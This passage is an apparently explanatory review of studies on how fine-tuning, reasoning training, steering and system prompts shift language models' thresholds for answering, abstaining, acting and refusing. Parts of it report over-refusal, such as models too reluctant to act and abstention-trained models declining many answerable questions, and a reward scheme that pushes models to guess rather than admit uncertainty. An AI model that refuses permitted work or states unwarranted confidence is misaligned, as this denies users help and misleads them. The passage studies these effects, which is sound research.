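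Later work found less regular cases. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that the size of the shift after RLHF varies, so they trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of Llama 70B's log probabilities, which suggests that RLHF did more than change their scale.

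### When should a model decline to answer?

A model that may say "I don't know" also needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes the cost explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence target stated in the prompt. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

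$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is above $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds $t$ and otherwise decline. The table gives the expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and for one with an 80% chance.

| Target $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 60% chance | Expected score, 80% chance | Best policy |
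|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Answer both |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Answer both |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Answer only the second |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | Decline both |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in the first row, a model can never score higher by declining to answer than by guessing. Most benchmarks are scored this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

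Such scoring can reward a loss of calibration. Suppose the model in the opening example declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 65%. Before fine-tuning, it answers 50 questions and gets 40 right. Fine-tuning then doubles its log-odds, which leaves its ranking of the answers unchanged, and it answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its score on a benchmark without penalties rises from 40 to 70. With a deduction of 1.86 points per error, the penalty that matches a 65% target, its score falls from 21.4 to 14.3.

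RLVR rewards answers the same way those nine benchmarks score them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward doesn't penalise guessing, and that training with it often makes models give more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. This suggests that reasoning models will decline to answer less often than they should.

### Does reasoning training change the threshold for abstaining?

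Two studies found that reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that have no good answer, such as mathematics problems with a missing fact or questions based on a false assumption. Reasoning training made the models decline fewer of these questions, although it raised their accuracy on other questions. The Tülu models, whose developers published a copy after each training stage, declined a smaller share of these unanswerable questions after the RLVR stage.

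The share of unanswerable questions a model declines is a hit rate, which alone can't distinguish a moved threshold from lost discrimination. Suppose a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.1. After training, it declines only 40% of the unanswerable ones. If it now declines 9% of the answerable ones, $d'$ is still 1.1 and only the threshold has moved. If it still declines 20% of them, $d'$ has fallen to 0.6.

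*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives results for both answerable and unanswerable questions. It compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributes the poorer abstention to the reasoning training. The models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. But it scores answerable questions by the share answered correctly, which counts a wrong answer and a needless "I don't know" as the same failure. The false-alarm rate is therefore missing here too, and neither study's figures show whether reasoning training reduced discrimination or only made the models more likely to answer in general.

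Training can also move the threshold toward declining more questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave models 1,000 questions, along with documents found by a search, and compared models fine-tuned to abstain with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. The 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align model declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% before the training, and the 7-billion-parameter version declined 90%, up from 57%. But these models attempted only 44% and 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 79%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved the models along the existing trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving that trade-off.

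A rough calculation from these rates gives both models a $d'$ of about 1.08 after training. If we take 79% as the minimum share of answerable questions that the original models attempted, their $d'$ was at least 0.97 for the larger model and 0.43 for the smaller one. The larger model's figures are therefore consistent with a change in threshold alone, but don't prove it, and the smaller model's discrimination may have improved or worsened. The criterion clearly moved in both models, from at least 0.31 to −0.72 in the larger and from at least 0.58 to −0.70 in the smaller.

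The trained models were not very selective about which answerable questions they declined. The original 3-billion-parameter model was right on 43% of the answerable questions that its trained version declined, compared with 49% of all answerable questions.

### An evidence scale for deciding to act

A criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of questions in the benchmark, so it can't be compared across benchmarks. Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to avoid this problem. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule computes how much the tool would help.

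The rule gives the object in the question a state $v$, a whole number that is zero when everything is normal. A very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. Each tool moves the state by one to three steps in one direction. The evidence for using it is the reduction in distance from normal:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \text{change}|$$

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture moves the very dry room to a state of 0, so $\Delta U = 2$ and the right answer is "Yes". It moves the dangerously wet room to a state of 5, so $\Delta U = -2$ and the right answer is "No". A model therefore needs to use the room's state as well as the humidifier's effect to answer correctly. There are 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for every situation.

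For each model, the researchers fit a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each level of evidence:

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid \Delta U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\Delta U-\tau)}}$$

The slope $a$ measures discrimination, which here is how well the model distinguishes helpful from unhelpful actions. The crossing point $\tau$ is the threshold, the level of evidence at which the model is equally likely to output "Yes" or "No". A positive $\tau$ means the model outputs "Yes" too rarely.

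Of 21 open models whose threshold the researchers could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to act. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone doesn't determine the threshold.

Dong and colleagues advise reading only the sign of $\tau$ and its rank among models, because its value is not a precise measure of evidence. The models responded to whether an action made things worse, not to how much it helped or harmed. They accepted actions that left the state no better about as often as helpful ones, and their "Yes" rate jumped between $\Delta U = -1$ and 0 instead of rising smoothly. In 9 of the 21 models, the "Yes" rate never reached one half, so $\tau$ is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

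They also compared models with their reasoning mode switched off and on. Reasoning significantly increased the slope in four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in no larger one. In three larger Qwen models, it instead moved the threshold significantly towards acting. In Qwen3.5 27B, for instance, $\tau$ fell from 2.67 to 1.57 while the slope went from 0.57 to 0.53. This compares two ways of running the same model, not models before and after reasoning training, but it measures discrimination, which the abstention studies do not.

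### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues then tried to change only the threshold. They began with *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Their vector was the difference between the model's average activations on questions it had answered "Yes" and on those it had answered "No", regardless of whether those answers were correct.

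The researchers then trained an unsteered copy of the model, fitted with a small trainable add-on, to match the steered model's probabilities for the answer token on 940 questions. This process, *distillation*, puts the effect of the steering into the weights. They repeated it with three random seeds for each of four models and measured the results on the other 940 questions. As a control, they distilled from a model steered along a random vector of the same length.

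| Model | Slope $a$, before → after | Threshold $\tau$, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Change in $\tau$, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% | −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% | −0.10 |

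Fine-tuning moved the threshold towards acting in all four models. The change was more than twice its standard error in three of them and just under twice in Gemma. According to the fitted curves, Qwen3 8B answered "Yes" to 46% of clearly helpful actions ($\Delta U = 2$) and 12% of clearly harmful ones ($\Delta U = -2$) before fine-tuning, and to 91% and 52% after it. Accuracy still rose, because the model had answered "Yes" so rarely before.

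No model's slope changed significantly, but that doesn't show that the slopes stayed the same. An equivalence test, which checks whether a change is small enough to ignore, put the change at no more than 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma. The test was inconclusive for Qwen3 8B and Mistral, and Mistral's slope fell by 0.17, more than a quarter of its original value.

The method also favoured this outcome, because Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength that moved $\tau$ furthest while keeping the slope and $d'$ close to their original values. They reasonably call the result an existence proof. It shows that fine-tuning *can* move the threshold with little change to the slope or $d'$, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually does.

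A random vector of the same length as the real one is a weaker control than it seems, because it changed the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" only about one eighth to one fortieth as much. The researchers therefore strengthened two random vectors per model until they disturbed the answers as much as the real vector did. Of these eight vectors, four left the threshold roughly where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to everything. None moved the threshold towards acting while preserving discrimination.

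### The effect on other benchmarks

The four distilled models had trained only on questions about physical tools. Dong and colleagues tested them on six other benchmarks, in which a model must decide, for example, whether to call an outside tool, whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, or whether one step of a plan must come before another. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score, the criterion $c$ moved towards acting. The change was between 0.04 and 0.07 on When2Call, but between 0.55 and 1.97 on QuestBench, the test of whether a problem has enough information.

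AUROC hardly changed on the five benchmarks where the researchers could read the probabilities of the answer tokens. The largest change in any model was 0.012, and all 20 changes passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02. AUROC is better evidence about discrimination than $d'$, which can mislead when the two bell curves differ in width. Their widths differed on QuestBench, where $d'$ rose by 0.72 in Qwen3 8B while AUROC fell by 0.012.

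QuestBench includes 288 pairs of nearly identical problems, where one problem in each pair has enough information and the other doesn't. The original Qwen3 8B preferred "Yes" more strongly for the complete problem in 92% of the pairs, and the distilled version did so in 93% to 94%. But the original answered "No" to both problems in 187 pairs. The distilled version answered both problems correctly in 117 of those pairs and answered "Yes" to both in another 59.

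This helps mainly when a model starts out too reluctant to act. Balanced accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points on every benchmark where that was the case. It mostly fell where a model had been too ready to act, usually by less than 5 points but by nearly 10 for Mistral on When2Tool.

A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to know which way to move the threshold. Across five benchmarks, steering five models towards acting reduced balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of the steering, balanced accuracy fell in only one. They also used the same 50 examples to choose a constant to add to the score of one answer token, which is the equivalent, for decisions, of refitting a cutoff on confidence. This worked about as well as steering wherever there was such a token.

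### A readiness to act or a preference for "yes"?

When "Yes" means "act", a model that has only learned to favor the word "Yes" looks readier to act. Dong and colleagues separated this word preference from readiness to act by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is readier to act should then say "No" more often, while a model that favors "Yes" will say "Yes" more often and so appear less ready to act.

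In Qwen3 8B, distillation raised the rate of acting by 30 points under the original wording and lowered it by 11 under the reversed wordings. The average of the two changes, about 9 points, reflects readiness to act. The remaining 20 or so points come from a preference for "Yes". This preference accounts for more than half of the shift in each of the four models, and for all of it in Gemma.

To test whether more than a word preference carried over to other tasks, the researchers distilled two of the models from a different teacher, whose score for "Yes" they had raised by a constant. These students shifted at least as far as the steered teacher's students on the benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, but less far on the two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer. The differences in $c$ on those two were small, between 0.025 and 0.074, and in Qwen3 8B the preference for "Yes" alone still produced half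 to three quarters of the full effect.

Dong and colleagues suggest that training on yes-or-no judgments with RLHF or GRPO may change a model's readiness to act in the same way, but they didn't test this. Their questions also all use one template and come from one domain.

### Training on correct labels

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on the correct answers to the same 940 questions and 263 more. This raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points and changed both the slope and the threshold.

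| Model | Slope, before → after | Threshold, before → after | Threshold if only the slope had changed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 1.09 | +2.33 → −0.02 | +1.0 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 1.22 | +1.88 → +0.18 | +1.2 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 1.56 | +2.17 → −0.41 | +0.5 | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 1.16 | +3.47 → +0.08 | +1.8 | 79% |

The fourth column, calculated from the fitted curves, shows where the thresholds would have fallen if the model's general leaning towards "No" had stayed fixed. That leaning is the log-odds of "Yes" when the evidence is zero, which equals $-a\tau$. Even with the leaning fixed, a steeper curve crosses one half nearer to zero. The actual thresholds fell further than this, so the labels changed the leaning too.

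This makes sense because training on correct labels penalizes a misplaced threshold as well as poor discrimination. When the researchers shuffled the labels among similar questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points, so the gains came from the link between question and answer, not from practice with the format. However, the two experiments differed in learning rate as well as targets, and the rate for training on labels was 20 times as high as the rate for distillation.

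The improvement in discrimination also didn't carry over to the outside benchmarks, where $d'$ rose in some models and fell in others. Training on shuffled labels changed $d'$ by similar amounts. The shift in threshold generalized much more than what the models learned about tools.

### Two ways to change behaviour without training

A *system prompt* is an instruction that a developer places before the user's messages. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how system prompts affect refusals. They gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under eight types of system prompt, each written at three levels of detail. The types included instructions to answer directly, to refuse anything unsafe and to ask for clarification. A refusal counted as a hit if the request was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless.

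The type of prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion than on $d'$. Of the variation that other factors in the statistical model left unexplained, it explained 29% for the criterion and 8% for $d'$. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts to answer and 0.30 with prompts to refuse, and it was lower with prompts to refuse in all 13 models. At a typical $d'$ of 2.37, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, lowering the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, with no significant effect on $d'$.

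Some of the small differences in $d'$ may come from the scoring. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted any response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, even a clarifying question in reply to a harmful request. Prompts to ask for clarification had one of the lowest values of $d'$, 2.28, compared with 2.46 for prompts to answer. A language model assigned the labels, and a human rater agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 requests under a given prompt.

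Cacioli found that raising the sampling temperature moved the threshold but also changed discrimination, contrary to a preregistered prediction that only the threshold would move. The test used 168,000 trivia answers from three models, at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2.0. Confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the answer, so AUROC here measures correctness discrimination. As the temperature rose, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while accuracy fell, from 59% to 34% in the base version of Llama 3 8B.

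Temperature scaling rescales confidence in answers the model has already given, whereas raising the sampling temperature changes the answers themselves. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 90%. At a temperature near zero, it always gives that answer. At a temperature of 1, it is wrong one time in ten, but each wrong answer has a probability of 10% or less, so the additional mistakes are easy to detect by their low confidence.

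Prompting didn't shift the criterion alone in Cacioli's study either. An instruction to be cautious barely moved the criterion and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25 in units of $d_a$, a version of $d'$ that allows the two distributions to have unequal widths. This is compatible with Gupta and Tanwisuth's result, because they measured how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas Cacioli measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

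The same data include Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, the base and tuned versions had a similar $d_a$, 1.45 and 1.39, but criteria of −1.92 and −2.40. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly changed the threshold. But whether it left discrimination alone depends on the measure and the temperature. AUROC was 0.836 for the base model and 0.773 for the tuned one, with confidence intervals that are far apart. At a temperature of 0.1, $d_a$ was higher in the tuned model, at 1.43 against 1.03.

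## When does fine-tuning change discrimination too?

Fine-tuning can move a model's threshold without affecting its discrimination, but some fine-tuned models discriminate much better than the versions they came from, and others discriminate worse. This is true of both class discrimination, such as telling AI-written texts from human ones, and correctness discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

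### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the final post-trained version of each, whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Both versions of a model received the same plain prompt. The table gives $d'$ for each base model, then for its final version. $d'$ is positive if the model prefers the answer "AI" more strongly for AI texts than for human ones.

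| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

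On average, $d'$ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. In five of these, the base model had a $d'$ of at least 0.43, so post-training reduced a real ability. In the other nine, the base model was near or below chance, so it had no useful ability to lose, but its preferences became more strongly reversed.

The models' internal activations contained the information needed to identify the author. Laubrock trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the author from these activations. Their median $d'$ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers based only on word frequencies did at least as well, so the cues were largely ordinary features of vocabulary and style.

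Showing a model 16 labelled examples before each text raised $d'$ reliably in 12 of 17 conditions. This suggests that $d'$ was low partly because the models took the wrong features as signs of AI authorship, which examples can correct. But even with the examples, the post-trained model had a lower $d'$ than its base model in all five comparisons.

### Why a threshold can't make d' negative

Suppose the evidence for "AI" follows two bell curves of equal width, and the curve for human texts lies one standard deviation *above* the curve for AI texts, so $d'$ is −1 wherever the threshold is. With the threshold midway between the peaks, the model answers "AI" for 31% of the AI texts and 69% of the human ones. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation changes these rates to 50% and 84%, and raising it by the same amount changes them to 16% and 50%.

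A model's evidence can be reversed in this way when it relies on misleading cues. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI writing. These cues were misleading in the chat messages, because the AI messages were less noun-heavy than the students' messages. The right cues also depend on the kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes also ordered the messages the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. A model that relies on the same cues for every kind of text can therefore be above chance on one kind and below chance on another.

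Post-training also made the models' preferences more extreme. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds of "AI" against "human" had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. This wider spread can't explain the fall in $d'$, because Laubrock calculated $d'$ from AUROC, which depends only on how the log-odds rank the texts. The fall means that the ranking became less accurate.

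The post-trained models also reacted more strongly to the stated share of AI texts. When that share goes from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds rise by $\ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77$ for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the rise was 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six models, though it varied with the prompt's wording.

### Where does the change arise?

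Laubrock tested the copies of OLMo 2 and Apertus that the developers saved after each training stage. On the textbook summaries, SFT accounted for the whole decline. In Apertus, $d'$ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through the later stages. In OLMo 2, it fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44. There were exceptions, such as one version of OLMo 3 whose $d'$ fell on the chat messages only after DPO.

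Laubrock used *activation patching* to find the change inside the network. A language model computes an internal state for every token at every layer, and each state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. He ran one version of a model on a prompt, copied its states at chosen positions in one layer into the other version, and then completed the second version's computation. If this also transfers the first version's behaviour, the copied states contain the difference between the versions.

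Copying the base model's states for the text into the SFT version of Apertus at layer 16 of 32 barely changed its $d'$, which was −0.11 instead of the usual −0.04. Copying the base model's states for the question and answer cue, which came after the text, raised $d'$ to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. Copying these states in the opposite direction lowered the base model's $d'$ to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. So by the middle of the network, the difference in discrimination came from how the models used the text to answer the question.

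In the lower layers, however, the text states carried part of the difference in Apertus, though none in OLMo 2. The patched models sometimes scored outside the range of the two original models, as with the −0.42, so the figures can't be read as exact shares of the effect.

### Fine-tuning can also repair a judgment

Laubrock repeated the test with true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Post-training had the opposite effect on these. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of several base models did not. The table shows $d'$ for the answers of the four models that gave clear results. The highest value the test could measure was 4.54.

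| Model | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything. Their $d'$ was also low, so moving the threshold would not have been enough to fix them. SFT repaired both models. The cause may be how the base models represented negation. In those models, a probe trained on statements without negation ordered negated statements the wrong way round, as if it detected only whether the city and country belonged together and not the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ordered them correctly.

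Post-training changed the answers much less for non-negated statements about miscellaneous facts. The base models' answers on these statements were already almost as good as the probes, so training had little unused information to bring out.

Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus for a possible reason why the models got better at judging whether statements were true but worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Both datasets contained thousands of requests for the first kind of judgment, but he found none for the second. This fits the idea that models learn to use information well only for tasks they practise, but the evidence is a correlation across two datasets.

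### Correct, stereotyped and random labels

He therefore tested the effect of the labels directly. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of German news articles. Depending on the model, the labels on these judgments were correct, stereotyped, or random. The stereotyped labels called the more formal half of the human articles, and the more formal half of the AI articles, "AI". As a further control, he added an unrelated question about the topic of the same articles. The table gives the average $d'$ over three training runs.

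| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct | Stereotyped | Random | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved discrimination on news and textbook texts, including texts by AI models that had written none of the training articles. On the chat messages, the same training lowered $d'$ below zero. Probes could still separate the chat messages about as well as before (1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model), so the information was still in the model.

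The model seems to have applied what it learned about news to the chat messages. To test this, Laubrock scored the chat messages with a probe that separated AI from human news in the base model before fine-tuning. The answers of the models trained on correct labels correlated with these scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels.

The effect of the stereotyped labels depended on whether the stereotype was true. Compared with random labels, they raised $d'$ by 0.29 on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. They lowered it by the same amount on the newspaper segments, where the AI texts were less formal, but this decrease could be due to chance.

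The experiment shows that a small set of labels can improve a judgment or reverse it. It doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 model, because training on the conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline. The official training used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, while this experiment trained only a small add-on.

### Does fine-tuning change how confidence ranks answers?

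Correctness discrimination depends on which answers the model gets wrong, and fine-tuning can change those as well as the model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested the effect of SFT on 216 combinations of 12 confidence metrics, six models and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

The study measured ranking by the *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR). It discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

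$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where "ideal" means discarding the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than discarding at random. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, but it also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

After SFT, PRR was significantly worse in 43 combinations and significantly better in 47. These counts are hard to interpret because some metrics rise with confidence and others, such as entropy, fall. For BART Base, a small older model, the change in PRR on SQuAD was +0.63 for average token log probability and −0.64 for average token entropy. These figures almost certainly describe the same improvement with opposite signs, but the counts seem to include one as an improvement and the other as a deterioration.

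For average token log probability alone, PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and fell in the other five, four of which were in mathematics. Some of the improvement may come from learning the task, since, according to the paper, the models' outputs before SFT were not really attempts at it. When the comparison started from the end of the first pass over the training data, only two of the 216 combinations became significantly worse.

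SFT tended to raise token probabilities whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose from one pass to the next on 53% of the questions, but the answer also improved on only 8% of them all. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data. An equal rise for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged, but an uneven rise can put a wrong answer to a familiar-looking question above a right answer to an unfamiliar one.

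The effect on a new task also varied between models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on part of TruthfulQA and used average token log probability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the rest. AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.55 in Qwen 2.5 14B but rose from 0.40 to 0.52 in Gemma 2 9B. A developer who sets a confidence cutoff before fine-tuning therefore needs to recheck both the cutoff and the ranking of answers by confidence afterwards.

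### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Ordinary SFT has no target for confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) added one when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They drew ten responses to each training question and measured the agreement rate. They set the target confidence to the share of answers with that agreement rate that were right. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right half the time, the target would be 50%. The model learned to give its most common answer, right or wrong, followed by this number.

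The table shows the results after training on a mixture of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The questions in the last three rows came from benchmarks that the training didn't include.

| Test questions | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
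| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Calibration and discrimination improved greatly on the kinds of question used in training, while accuracy barely changed. On the new benchmarks, AUROC rose by an average of only 0.05, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used the agreement rates themselves as targets, without looking up the accuracy. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The agreement rates were therefore enough for the model to learn which answers deserved more confidence, but using the accuracies brought its confidence levels closer to how often it was right.

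The new skill was also specific to the task the model was trained on. The researchers showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to state its confidence in single answers did not improve these choices, and training it on the choices did not improve its stated confidence. If both tasks used the same internal estimate of confidence, training on either should have helped with the other.

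Training on both tasks together worked better. AUROC for stated confidence on the three new benchmarks reached 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66, and ECE fell to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15. Joint training also improved the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B, but the model's choices between two questions were slightly worse than after training on those choices alone.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum and had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe of the model's internal activations reached 0.837, so the activations contained much more information about its mistakes than its stated confidence did. He had preregistered the experiment, setting out the method and the criteria for success in advance.

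He drew ten responses to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Calculating these targets required an answer key because they were based on how often the responses were right, not how often they agreed. To avoid training on wrong answers, he planned to keep only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

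The attempt failed, with AUROC dropping to 0.509. Under the preregistered rules, the project should have stopped there. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.501 for a version trained on the same confidence targets in shuffled order, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. However, he designed this experiment after seeing the first one fail, so it needs independent replication.

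The trained model gave one of two confidence values on almost all of the 1,000 test questions. It gave 95% on 498 questions and got 77% of them right, and it gave 5% on 494 and got 22% right. Its confidence was therefore about 18 points too high in the first group and about 17 points too low in the second. Two values are enough to separate many of the mistakes from the correct answers, but they leave no way to express moderate confidence.

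The model's accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%, so it was making different mistakes after training, which could explain part of the change in AUROC. Training on wrong answers is probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy, because the filtered version, trained only on right answers, lost just as much accuracy.

### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Even a useful confidence score may measure something other than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked a model to answer a question and rate its confidence, then showed it its answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this later choice.

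He computed two AUROCs from the same confidence scores, one for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The difference between them is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For four instruction-tuned models on two benchmarks, the median difference was 0.13 when the models chose from ten verbal ratings, 0.20 when they gave a number from 0 to 100, and 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities were also better at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of stated confidence.

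One objection to this comparison is that confidence could predict commitment perfectly even if it contained only information about correctness. This would happen if a model stood by exactly those answers to which it had given at least 70% confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, adding a vector associated with stated confidence to the internal activations also changed how often the model later declined to answer. This suggests that stating confidence and declining to answer share an internal cause.

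Kumaran tested only fine-tuned models, not their base versions, so his results don't show that fine-tuning created the difference. Training that makes a model more likely to commit to an answer might also raise its stated confidence without changing its knowledge, but this hasn't been tested.

### What would show that discrimination is unchanged?

A claim that discrimination didn't change needs an equivalence test, not just a test that finds no significant difference. In an equivalence test, the whole confidence interval (by convention a 90% one) must lie within a margin that the researcher has set in advance. On the chat messages, Laubrock's average change in $d'$ was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to +0.16. The change isn't significant, but the interval includes losses larger than the average loss over all the texts.

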